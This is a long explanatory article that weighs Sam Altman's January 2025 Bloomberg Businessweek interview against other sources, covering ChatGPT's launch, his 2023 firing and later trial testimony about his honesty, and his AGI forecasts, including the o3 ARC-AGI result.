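# Sam Altman's January 2025 interview with Bloomberg Businessweek

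## How the interview came about, and the launch of ChatGPT

In early January 2025, shortly after ChatGPT turned two, Bloomberg Businessweek published a long interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot. The interview covered ChatGPT's launch, how OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and how he came back five days later. It also covered when he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do what skilled people do across most important work), how dangerous he thought it was, and how he would get on with Elon Musk and the incoming Trump administration.

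Altman, born in 1985, left Stanford to run Loopt, a location-sharing app. Loopt was in the first group of companies funded by Y Combinator, a programme that invests in very young startups and coaches their founders. He ran Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019, and co-founded OpenAI in 2015 with Musk and others. His interviewer, Josh Tyrangiel, had once edited Bloomberg Businessweek. According to his Simon & Schuster author page, Tyrangiel now writes for The Atlantic and has published a book on practical uses of AI.

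Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman offers clues about where OpenAI is headed* repeats Bloomberg's explanation that OpenAI's press team suggested the interview so that Altman could look back over the previous two years and "clarify a few things". His answers may be true, but they are an interested party's account, so they are worth comparing with what other people who were there remember.

On Sunday 5 January Altman also published a post, *Reflections*, on his own blog. At the end he thanked Tyrangiel "for sort of prompting this" and said he wished they had had more time. The post and the interview overlap so much that coverage often conflates them, but several of the best-known lines appear in only one. In the post Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, and that the company was turning towards superintelligence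 (AI far beyond human ability). He told Tyrangiel that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term and that the way to deal with its risks was to "ship product and learn", and he accused the old board of "real deception". *Time*'s article clearly and reliably distinguishes between the two sources.

Altman says in the interview that he launched ChatGPT over his colleagues' objections, but in the post he mentions no objections and writes that "we" thought the launch would be worth doing.

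### Why OpenAI began as a nonprofit

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, Altman said the founders chose a nonprofit because they didn't expect to have a business. They meant to publish papers and had no plan for a product. On The Social Radars, a podcast recorded in December 2024, he gave the same reason and added that a nonprofit seemed right "especially given that we had these safety concerns".

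Then the bills came. The neural networks that OpenAI was building kept improving as researchers trained them with more computing power, so the best strategy turned out to be a single giant training run that took up most of the lab's machines. Altman told The Social Radars that the founders had expected AI research to be expensive but were off by a factor of about a hundred. (In the blog post this became "no idea". He began with the same phrase on the podcast and then corrected himself, and the corrected version is probably nearer the truth.)

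Donations could not cover that gap. In May 2026, Altman testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure. He said that he and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, had raised about $50 million from charitable backers, but the work needed hundreds of millions and then billions, The Mendocino Voice reported. After Musk left the board in February 2018, the remaining directors approved a for-profit subsidiary that could sell equity to investors, while the nonprofit's board kept control of everything. Microsoft invested in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by the time of the interview, according to Time.

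OpenAI was one of the most valuable startups in the world, but its handful of directors did not answer to shareholders. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered Altman a job. He returned as chief executive on 22 November, with a mostly new board.

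### Who decided to launch ChatGPT

In 2022 OpenAI was a research lab with a small business selling programmers access to its language models. Programmers could try the models on a test page called the playground, and Altman says the company noticed that they enjoyed just talking to the models. In response, OpenAI built a chatbot, ChatGPT, using a model called GPT-3.5, and released it on 30 November.

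Altman told Tyrangiel that he forced the release of ChatGPT through. Fast Company Middle East quotes him as saying that the rest of the company asked, "Why are you making us launch this?" They told him it was a bad decision and that ChatGPT wasn't ready. He added that he rarely settles matters by decree but did so here. Jon Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, an article for Sherwood News, also quotes Altman as saying he told the team they had "something on our hands that we do not appreciate here".

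Altman gave Stratechery a fuller account. OpenAI had finished training a much stronger model, GPT-4, in about August 2022, and originally planned to release a chatbot with it. Staff had got used to GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 looked poor to them, and they feared that nobody would care about it. Altman and a few others had the opposite worry, that if GPT-4 and the chat window arrived together, the public would feel that a machine had more or less passed the Turing test, which judges whether a computer can pass for a person in conversation. They preferred to release the chat window first, with the weaker model. Most people disagreed, he says, and "finally I just said, 'Let's do it'".

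People at OpenAI did argue about whether to release ChatGPT. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC that the executives had spent a whole meeting on the question (his remarks are reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*). On OpenAI's (2025) own podcast, the research chief Mark Chen and the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, recalled doubts lasting until the night before the launch. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, had tried ten hard questions on the model and thought only about five of the answers were acceptable.

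It is less clear who won the argument. Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, two researchers who worked on the launch, spoke to The Verge for *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) a few weeks before Altman's interview appeared. They said that John Schulman, another co-founder, pushed for an early release alongside Altman and made the final decision with two weeks of November left. Schulman had also resisted a plan to narrow the product to meetings, writing or coding. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of those two weeks on red teaming, attacking its own system to find out how it could go wrong.

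An older report fits Altman's version even less well. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes article from February 2023, soon after the launch, which reported that "Altman and company" had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 in favour of more specialised tools. They revived it in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside OpenAI. Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it". If that is right, Altman had at least accepted shelving the product before he insisted on launching it.

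These accounts can be reconciled. Schulman may have settled the matter within the team and Altman for the company, and a chief executive who says "let's do it" after a long argument will naturally remember that as the moment of decision. Altman surely supported the launch, since Fedus and Kim also say he did. But his account leaves out Schulman, who had left for Anthropic, a rival, by the time Altman gave it.

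"The rest of the company" is also too broad. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2023) that many employees outside the project, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch. The resistance seems to have come from the people building ChatGPT and from some executives. Their recorded objections are mostly that it would flop or look shoddy, and nobody in these accounts says it was too dangerous to release.

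### What they expected, and what happened

Expectations for ChatGPT were low. Staff told The Verge that most guesses in a Slack poll ranged from 10,000 to 50,000 users. One person suggested a million, which others called wildly optimistic. The Atlantic reported that the highest guess in a betting pool on first-week users was 100,000. According to Business Insider, Brockman later wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4.

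ChatGPT passed a million users within five days and 30 million within two months. By the end of 2023 OpenAI was counting weekly active users, a stricter measure, so the earlier figures aren't directly comparable with the later ones. Altman wrote in his post that weekly users grew from about 100 million around the time of his firing to more than 300 million a year later. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the number passed 400 million in February 2025.

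Altman says his experience at Y Combinator helped him see within the week that ChatGPT would take off. He had learned to look for traffic whose daily peaks and nightly lows both keep rising. Traffic from passing curiosity spikes and then falls because people don't return, whereas rising lows mean that people are coming back and bringing others with them. He told Stratechery that ChatGPT's daily surge broke the servers, and that when traffic fell at night, colleagues declared the craze over, but the next day's peak was higher. By the fifth day he recognised the early growth pattern of Reddit, Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe, and he says he gathered the company to warn them that things were about to get "very crazy".

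Other people also remember the rapid growth, but not all of them remember expecting it to last. Turley said on the OpenAI podcast that he suspected a broken dashboard on day one, assumed on day three that the craze would die off, and decided on day four that ChatGPT would change the world, a day before Altman says he knew. The podcast's host, Andrew Mayne, who was also at OpenAI in 2022, recalled Altman telling staff at a Christmas party several weeks after the launch that interest was going to die down. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's account, though he may have been calming an exhausted office, or Mayne may be misremembering. Lenny Bogdonoff, an engineer there at the time, remembers it more as Mayne does. New Savanna's *Inside ChatGPT, keeping the lights on while bailing out the hold* (2026) quotes him as saying that "everyone assumed the initial surge would settle", but that it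 "compounded week over week" instead. Early in 2023 the service was still going down for hours each day.

Launching ChatGPT with a weaker model than GPT-4 turned out to help. Altman told Stratechery that a launch with GPT-4 would have drawn even more users, at a time when OpenAI could barely serve the ones it had.

Altman says in the interview that he expected ChatGPT to do well and pushed it out for that reason. *OpenAI #10*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's long commentary on the interview and the post, notes that this differs from the usual story of a throwaway demo whose success surprised its makers. Yet when answering the complaint that he never told the board about the launch, Altman said in the same interview that he had not been announcing "a huge deal". The first statement helps his reputation as a judge of products, and the second helps him as an executive accused of not informing his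 directors. The two are compatible, since he could have expected a success without expecting the fastest-growing product he had ever seen. His launch-day posts, which Willison preserves, support this reading. He called ChatGPT "an early demo" with many limitations, and in the same thread predicted that talking to computers was "going to be a big deal, i think".

### The pitch to early recruits

Altman also told Tyrangiel how OpenAI had attracted its first researchers, years before it had anything to sell. "The pitch was just come build AGI", he said, in an answer that Zvi quotes. Altman thought it worked because the idea was heretical, which put off 99% of potential hires but left the talented and original ones. Chen lent this some support on the OpenAI podcast, where he said that his parents considered AGI a pie in the sky and kept asking him to go and work for Google until ChatGPT came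 out.

Zvi agrees that the pitch was powerful but objects that it was only half of what OpenAI told recruits. Based on leaked documents and the reports of people who joined, he says OpenAI also promised to build AGI safely, as a nonprofit, for the benefit of the world, and told recruits that Google DeepMind could not be trusted to build it first. Many who later left have named these promises as a main reason they joined. Zvi accuses Altman of trying to "rewrite history" by leaving them out.

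The accusation of motive is hard to test, but Zvi has the stronger case on the content of the pitch. Some of the best evidence comes from Altman. A few weeks before the interview appeared, he told The Social Radars that around the time of OpenAI's founding he was deeply worried that AGI "could be super dangerous if it goes badly". The post describes the original aim as building AGI and making it "broadly beneficial". The kindest reading of his answer to Tyrangiel is that he was explaining which part of the pitch filtered people, and said "just" unintentionally.

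The omission matters because those who left included Jan Leike, who helped to lead OpenAI's work on keeping future systems under human control. In the post, Altman explains departures mainly as the turnover that any fast-growing startup goes through. That might explain why someone who had joined simply to build AGI would leave, but Leike said when he quit in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

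## What Altman said about his firing, and what later testimony showed

Altman was in a hotel room in Las Vegas on Friday 17 November 2023 when OpenAI's directors fired him on a video call. Four of them had signed the decision the day before: Sutskever; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. They announced it on the company's website as soon as the call ended, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours.

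Altman told Tyrangiel, in a passage Zvi quotes, that two directors called on Saturday morning to talk about his coming back. He was "supermad" and said no, then said he would return only if the whole board quit. He now wishes he had "taken a different tack", though the demand felt just at the time. The two sides then argued over who should sit on a new board, and each thought some of the other's ideas were ridiculous.

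Altman says the directors kept telling him through Saturday and Sunday that a deal was nearly done and they were only waiting for legal advice. He asked whether they were telling him the truth, and they assured him he was coming back. On Sunday night they named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. Altman decided he was finished with OpenAI, "because that was real deception". On Monday morning the staff threatened to quit, and the board gave in.

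He was kinder about the directors' motives. That weekend, Toner told staff that destroying the company could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission, and people have made fun of her for it since. Altman called her remark "what courage of convictions actually looks like". He disagreed with everything the directors concluded and did, but he thought they sincerely feared that AGI was close and that OpenAI wasn't being responsible with it.

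Tyrangiel suggested to Altman that OpenAI's structure had made a clash inevitable, because the nonprofit's directors owed their loyalty to a mission while the company they controlled had investors, customers and employees who wanted it to grow. Altman largely agreed, saying that parts of the original conception, including the structure, "didn't work at all".

The theory explains why the firing failed better than why it happened. Altman said on Lex Fridman's podcast in early 2024 that the board had the legal power to fire him, but "in practice, it didn't quite work". The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026) describes Musk's lawyers playing the clip in court. The directors' own complaint was one that a board could have at any company. McCauley testified that she and the others had "real doubts" about whether they could believe Altman, as the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported.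 So Altman's praise for the directors' convictions may be sincere, but it also helps him by presenting a dispute about his honesty as one about AGI.

### Whether the directors deceived him

Zvi rejects the charge of "real deception". Zvi says Altman's side spent the weekend issuing public ultimatums, with deadlines about a day away, and threatening to destroy OpenAI if the board didn't comply. The directors couldn't comply, so they turned to Shear as a temporary chief executive who was willing to help Altman return. Zvi thinks they still meant to bring Altman back, and that Altman omits the ultimatums from his account.

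There were ultimatums. Oreskovic (2023), in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*, collected the reports as they came in. Staff had threatened to resign en masse after a deadline of 5 p.m. Pacific time on Saturday. Investors were planning to threaten lawsuits and to get Microsoft to withhold the computing power that OpenAI ran on. The directors had agreed "in principle" to resign and restore Altman, but had then wavered. By Sunday lunchtime in San Francisco, it was public knowledge that the deal wasn't done. Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023), in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse*, reported that the talks had stalled over the make-up and role of the board.

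These reports attribute the threats to employees, executives and investors. Altman's public messages were milder. On Saturday night, he posted that he loved the OpenAI team. Zvi responds that Altman could have blamed his allies but didn't try to. McCauley testified at the trial that directors had heard secondhand that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

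The best evidence about Sunday is the texts between Altman and Murati that came out at the trial. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, counts 78 messages over 14 hours and puts the famous ones at about 2:30 on Monday morning. Murati was in touch with the directors, who did not want Altman in their meeting. He asked her whether things looked "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Directionally very bad". She told him the board wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and when he asked who, she said a "rando twitch guy".

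The times are almost certainly in UTC, which is eight hours ahead of San Francisco in November. That would make 2:30 a.m. about 6:30 on Sunday evening in San Francisco. Robison (2023), in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*, had reported the appointment by 8:55 that night in San Francisco, or 11:55 in New York. If the exchange had taken place at 2:30 a.m. in either city, Altman would hardly have needed to ask for a name published hours earlier.

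(One document seems to conflict with this. A list of trial exhibits on Hugging Face gives 1:42 a.m. UTC for Toner's message telling staff about Shear, which would be before the texts. But the same entry describes that as late Sunday night Pacific time, when it would really have been 5:42 in the afternoon, so the label is probably wrong.)

Once correctly timed, the texts support Altman's account on one point. On the Sunday evening, before Shear's appointment was public, he asked Murati why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". So he didn't invent this complaint for Tyrangiel fourteen months later.

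On other points the texts fit his account badly. D'Angelo had been trying to get the board to agree to some arrangement, and Altman told Murati that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already turned it down, telling D'Angelo that it "doesn't work" and that it was time to prepare a plan B. This is hard to square with his account of waiting for the lawyers to finish the paperwork. He also asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. In the interview, he places the threat to quit after the deception, when "Monday morning rolls around". In the texts, he is discussing when to use it, and if the times are in UTC, the exchange had ended by about midnight on Sunday in San Francisco.

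Zvi's version also seems doubtful, because the directors don't sound as if they were planning to bring Altman back. Murati told Altman that they were convinced he had to go and had explained to her "why you can't be ceo". She wrote that they didn't care if everyone quit, as long as Altman's hand wasn't on AGI. Murati was on Altman's side by then and may have put this strongly, but the board itself said in a statement that Sunday that its decision was "the only path" to defend OpenAI's mission.

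It seems more likely that the board was divided than that it deceived Altman by deciding against him while telling him the opposite. The board agreed on Saturday to step down, one member was still looking for a compromise on Sunday, and by that evening the opponents of a deal had won. Altman could have heard honest assurances from a director who turned out not to speak for the rest. That would have felt like deception to him, and his anger is understandable.

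The appointment lasted about two days. According to The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*, Nadella announced at 12:17 on Monday morning that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. Employees threatened in a letter to follow them. Murati's name came first on it, and Sutskever also signed. Meanwhile, Altman and Microsoft's executives were discussing candidates for a new board. In a group text that GeekWire published, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, the two sides agreed on Altman's return. He didn't get the whole board replaced, because D'Angelo stayed.

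### His answers on candour

When Tyrangiel asked what the directors had meant by "consistently candid", Altman said he didn't think he had been doing anything "sneaky". He conceded only that, because OpenAI was moving so fast, "the board did not understand the full picture".

One complaint was about the launch of ChatGPT, which Altman said he had "a different memory and interpretation" of. Toner testified that the directors learned of the launch from social media and that she was used to the board not hearing about things (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, said that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

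Neither woman is a neutral witness. Toner voted to fire Altman. Zilis has four children with Musk, and Musk's lawyers represented her. Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial as it happened, noticed that her answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition. But Zilis texted Altman her sympathy on the day the board fired him, and she had left the board months before that vote, so the two women's agreement is still some evidence. Besides, Altman doesn't say in the interview that he told the board. His better defence is that a chat window on top of a model much like those OpenAI was already selling might not have seemed worth telling the directors about.

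Altman was more forthcoming about his attempts to change the board. He told Tyrangiel that he'd had issues with various directors over "conflicts or otherwise problematic behavior", and that they "were not happy" with how he had tried to remove them. He called it a lesson learned. At least one such conflict was real, because Zilis had a family tie to Musk, a competitor. In February 2023 Altman told her that she had to leave, and she explained to a friend that Musk's own AI effort had become well known.

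Zvi regards Altman's campaign against other directors, including Toner, as the main cause of the firing. He infers that Altman probably lied to directors about one another to get a majority. Toner's testimony is consistent with this. The Ringer reports that she told the court Altman had "a habit of putting words in other people's mouths" to steer colleagues.

The most damaging testimony came from Murati. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. As OpenAI prepared to release a new model, Altman told Murati that the company's legal department, under Jason Kwon, had said this one didn't need the board's approval. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman. When a lawyer asked Murati at her deposition whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said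 "No". She had checked with Kwon, and what he was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports this exchange and adds that she also called it a "misalignment" between the two men.

That word leaves room for a misunderstanding. Altman might have heard Kwon say something less definite and repeated it too confidently. Still, Murati's account is specific, and she heard the claim herself and checked it with Kwon. Moving fast might explain why directors didn't hear about a chatbot, but it doesn't explain telling a colleague that the lawyers had cleared something they hadn't. Murati said it was part of a pattern of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

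Sutskever had gathered many such complaints for the directors in autumn 2023. The Ringer quotes him as telling them that Altman was "consistently exhibiting a pattern of lying". Field describes a single 52-page memo, while the New Yorker wrote of several memos totaling about seventy pages, perhaps only because they counted different attachments. By some accounts, Murati supplied much of the material, including screenshots, records of texts, and allegations about Altman's time at Y Combinator. So the memos and Murati's testimony shouldn't count as two independent sources where they overlap.

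Sutskever also had his own quarrel with Altman, though his concerns could still have been valid. He testified that he had been thinking about them for about a year before the firing, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. On the Sunday of the crisis, Scott told colleagues that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss", in an email that Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reprints. Scott was hardly neutral either, since Microsoft wanted Altman back.

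Altman complained to Tyrangiel that after his return there was "another government investigation, another old board member leaking fake news to the press". Time pointed out that he did not say which stories were fake. Zvi instead accuses Altman or his allies of planting false stories during the crisis, and says the directors said far too little.

If Altman meant what Toner and McCauley had said publicly, "fake news" is a poor description. In 2024 they wrote that senior leaders at OpenAI had come to them about a "toxic culture of lying" and behaviour that could be called "psychological abuse". McCauley repeated the phrase "toxic culture of lying" in sworn testimony, and Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own concerns. The former directors could be wrong about Altman, but at least two senior leaders did complain to them.

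### The evidence on Altman's side

When Altman returned, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. In March 2024 the company announced that WilmerHale had attributed the firing to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between Altman and the old board, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

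This finding favours Altman, since outside lawyers had examined the matter and did not think the board had to fire him. But it does not clear him, because a chief executive can mislead people in ways that allow a board to dismiss him without requiring it to, and "loss of trust" is roughly what the directors had said. The New Yorker also found that WilmerHale had produced no written report, so nobody outside can check which allegations the lawyers investigated, what they made of the memos, or whether they believed Altman.

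Bret Taylor, who became chairman when Altman returned, and Larry Summers, another new director, defended him in a 2024 article, saying they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* reports that Taylor later testified that Altman had done a great job and had "been forthright with me and the other board members". Taylor has worked closely with Altman and could have noticed if he were hiding things. But he can speak only for the period since November 2023, during which Altman had good reason to be careful with his board.

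The defence also had Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testify. Musk had once called him a jackass. Altman's lawyers worked hard to portray Musk as erratic and self-interested. That may have been sound tactics, but it has no bearing on what Altman told his directors.

Murati, the most damaging witness against Altman, also supported him. She testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for firing him, and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She said her criticisms of him were "completely management related". She had been making some of them openly since September 2022, when she wrote him a list in which she complained of constant panic and changing priorities and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly.

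Toner was scathing about this, saying that Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising that "she was the wind", and that she seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her own complaints had contributed to the firing. But Murati could consistently believe both that Altman had misled her and that removing him overnight, without explaining why, would wreck the company. Her evidence about the safety review is also more credible because she wasn't trying to get rid of him.

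Altman denied the accusations under oath on 12 May 2026. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, began by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes. He said he was sure there had been some time in his life when he had not told the truth. Molo asked whether he told lies to advance his business interests, and Altman said no. When Molo asked whether he had misled people he did business with, Altman said "I do not think so". Molo listed so many people who had called Altman deceptive that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told him he had made his point. She also reminded the jurors that lawyers' questions are not evidence.

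Altman doubted that a lack of candour was the full reason for his firing. *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (Daily Journal, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They asked me to come back the next morning". This matches what he had told Tyrangiel about the Saturday call. His point is fair, since directors who thought him a habitual liar would not normally want him back within a day. But investors and staff were already putting pressure on the board by Saturday, so the directors may have called him only because they were frightened for the company.

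### The verdict

In the second week of the trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers said the outcome would depend on which witnesses the jury found credible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). On 18 May 2026 the jury instead found against Musk because he had filed his lawsuit too late, and the judge upheld the decision. Fast Company Middle East's *The OpenAI lawsuit became a master class* describes the decision as one of several embarrassments for the people involved.

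The jurors decided that Musk had missed the legal deadline for bringing his claim, so they didn't need to decide whether the claim was valid or whether Altman, Toner or Murati had told the truth. Altman won the case, but the verdict doesn't establish that he was candid. A verdict on the merits might not have established that either, because Musk was suing over what OpenAI had done with a charity's money and purpose, and Altman's dealings with his directors came up mainly as a reason to doubt his word.

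## When AGI would arrive, and how to make it safe

Altman told Tyrangiel that "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term" (quoted in VentureBeat, 2025). Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, so Altman was giving better than even odds of AGI within about four years, and the forecast can be checked at that date. Some people thought he had promised AGI sooner, and the headline of TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) contains this error. In his post, Altman's prediction for 2025 was only about AI agents, and he set no date for AGI.

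Four years was not a bold guess among people who run AI companies. Time noted that Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both thought AI could outsmart humans by 2026. A survey of more than 2,700 researchers produced a more cautious collective estimate, a 10% chance that AI could beat humans at most tasks by 2027.

### What would count as AGI

Altman also said that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", and he didn't define it precisely himself. In Asia Business Daily's (2025) translation, he came closest to a definition when he described AI that can do what a highly skilled human can do in important jobs. But he wasn't sure whether it had to match the best people in a field or only the 98th percentile, or how much it had to decide for itself. Keegan quotes him as saying that he had no "deep, precise answers there yet". His one concrete example was an AI that you could hire as a remote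 employee and that would be a great software engineer, which he thought many people would call "AGI-ish".

OpenAI's charter sets a much higher standard, defining AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. An excellent remote programmer might be useless at most of that work. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, cited the difficulty of robotics as one reason to doubt confident forecasts.

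OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly contained a third definition of AGI, which was AI capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's earliest investors. According to Time, OpenAI didn't expect to make any profit until 2029, so anyone who thought the profits had to be earned first would have expected Altman's forecast to fail. But the definition required only that the AI be "capable of" generating them, and the contract left that judgment to the "reasonable discretion" of OpenAI's board.

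Altman would rather not treat AGI as a yes-or-no question. In PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, a news item on the interview, he points to OpenAI's five levels of progress and says you could find people who would call each of them AGI. The levels are, in order, chatbots, reasoners, agents that act for their users, innovators that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. The remote engineer would be at about the third level.

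Altman offered a different test for superintelligence, whether AI could rapidly speed up scientific discovery. That sounds like a stronger version of level four, so an AI might come close to passing it while still being unable to run a company.

### The ARC-AGI score

To show how fast AI was progressing, Altman cited a result on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models in 2024, solved only 5%. Altman told Tyrangiel that the test's organisers had promised to treat 85% as a "pass", and that OpenAI's new reasoning model, o3, had scored 87.5% "with no custom work, just out of the box".

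*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, calls the result a genuine breakthrough. o3 scored 75.7% within the $10,000 budget that ARC Prize sets for its public leaderboard. But to reach 87.5%, it generated 1,024 attempts at each puzzle instead of six and used about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize later estimated that this cost roughly $4,560 a puzzle, compared with the $5 or so it had paid people.

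"Out of the box" is misleading too. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training and the scored ones were different, so this wasn't cheating. OpenAI staff also denied making a special version for the test, which may be what Altman meant by "no custom work". But the puzzles are supposed to test how well a system handles something new. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected, in a comment reprinted in Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, that a solver "should not need much specific 'training'" on the domain.

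The 85% pass mark was the score needed for ARC Prize's grand prize, which also required an efficient, open-source solution, and o3 was neither efficient nor open-source. ARC Prize wrote that passing its test "does not equate to achieving AGI" and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, so Asia Business Daily was wrong to call 85% the human level.

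OpenAI never released the model that Altman was describing. When it released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that this was a different model, with less computing power available and no direct training on the puzzles. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released version scores 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. It failed to answer most of the puzzles on the high setting, and it scored below 3% on a harder second edition of the test. Altman's figure was therefore a fair measure of what OpenAI could do in the laboratory at great expense, but a poor guide to how the released model would perform.

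### How the forecast has fared

Four days after the interview appeared, the columnist Parmy Olson attacked the forecast in Bloomberg's *Be Wary of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (2025). Altman admitted to Tyrangiel that his earlier date for AGI, 2025, was "totally random" and was just ten years after OpenAI's founding. Then, Olson wrote, he "breezily made another prediction in the same interview". She thinks his mix of humility and hype draws attention away from harder questions about the present.

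She is right about the method, since neither a presidential term nor a company's tenth birthday determines the pace of research. But a random guess can be close, and the new forecast looks much better now than it did when she wrote. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of OpenAI, suggested in response to the forecast that the gains from building ever larger language models were running out, but progress since then has counted against his view.

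Altman's own statements have wandered. Two weeks after the interview, with rumours spreading that OpenAI already had AGI, he told fans to cut their expectations "100x", as Fortune (2025) reported. That autumn he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no models able to do things people can't, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. He later told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days afterwards that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". (techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reprints both remarks.)

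By August 2026, Altman's date for AGI was the end of that year, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced the start of the "AGI era", as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported. In November, at an event held by the news site Semafor, Altman said you couldn't draw a sharp line and say that AGI had suddenly arrived. People shared a clip of this as an announcement that it had, a misreading that 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026) corrects. Without a clear point of arrival, a forecast of AGI is hard to prove wrong, so judging it depends on how AGI is defined.

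Altman seems to have been right about the easiest one, the remote software engineer, with more than two years to spare. He told Axios, in *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026), that Astra gives anyone starting a company "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". He also described a man he met who had used an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to make software that he sold to 50 people for about $500 a month. Altman sells these models and picked the example himself, so neither remark proves much. But people used to hire engineers to write software like that, and "AGI-ish" seems a fair term for an AI that can produce it.

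The charter's definition, by contrast, requires a highly autonomous system that is better than people at most paid work, including all manual work. Altman told the Semafor audience that OpenAI was using its AI to speed up the development of the next models, but "absolutely not" letting it design them without human supervision. Nobody can say with much confidence whether the remaining two years will be enough.

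Altman's test for superintelligence is scientific discovery. In June 2025 he expected systems with "novel insights" in 2026, according to *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (fasterplease). In November 2025 OpenAI expected only small discoveries in 2026, Business Today (2025) reported. In October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

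AI should be expected to succeed first in mathematics, though, because a computer can check a proof at once, while a new drug has to go through years of trials. Altman's test was about scientific discovery in general, so rapid progress in one field doesn't meet it. On 2 December he still described such discovery as in the future, saying that the next class of models would "discover new science", according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

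His prediction about agents was less accurate. In the post, he wrote that in 2025 they might "materially change the output of companies". The critic Ed Zitron told journalists to stop printing everything Altman said as if it were true. Ten months after the post, Altman remarked that most of the world "still thinks about AI as chatbots and better search", according to Business Today, which suggests that agents had not yet changed what most companies produced. Software was probably an exception. By June 2025, according to a summary by fasterplease, Altman thought agents had already changed how people write it.

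### The case for "ship product and learn"

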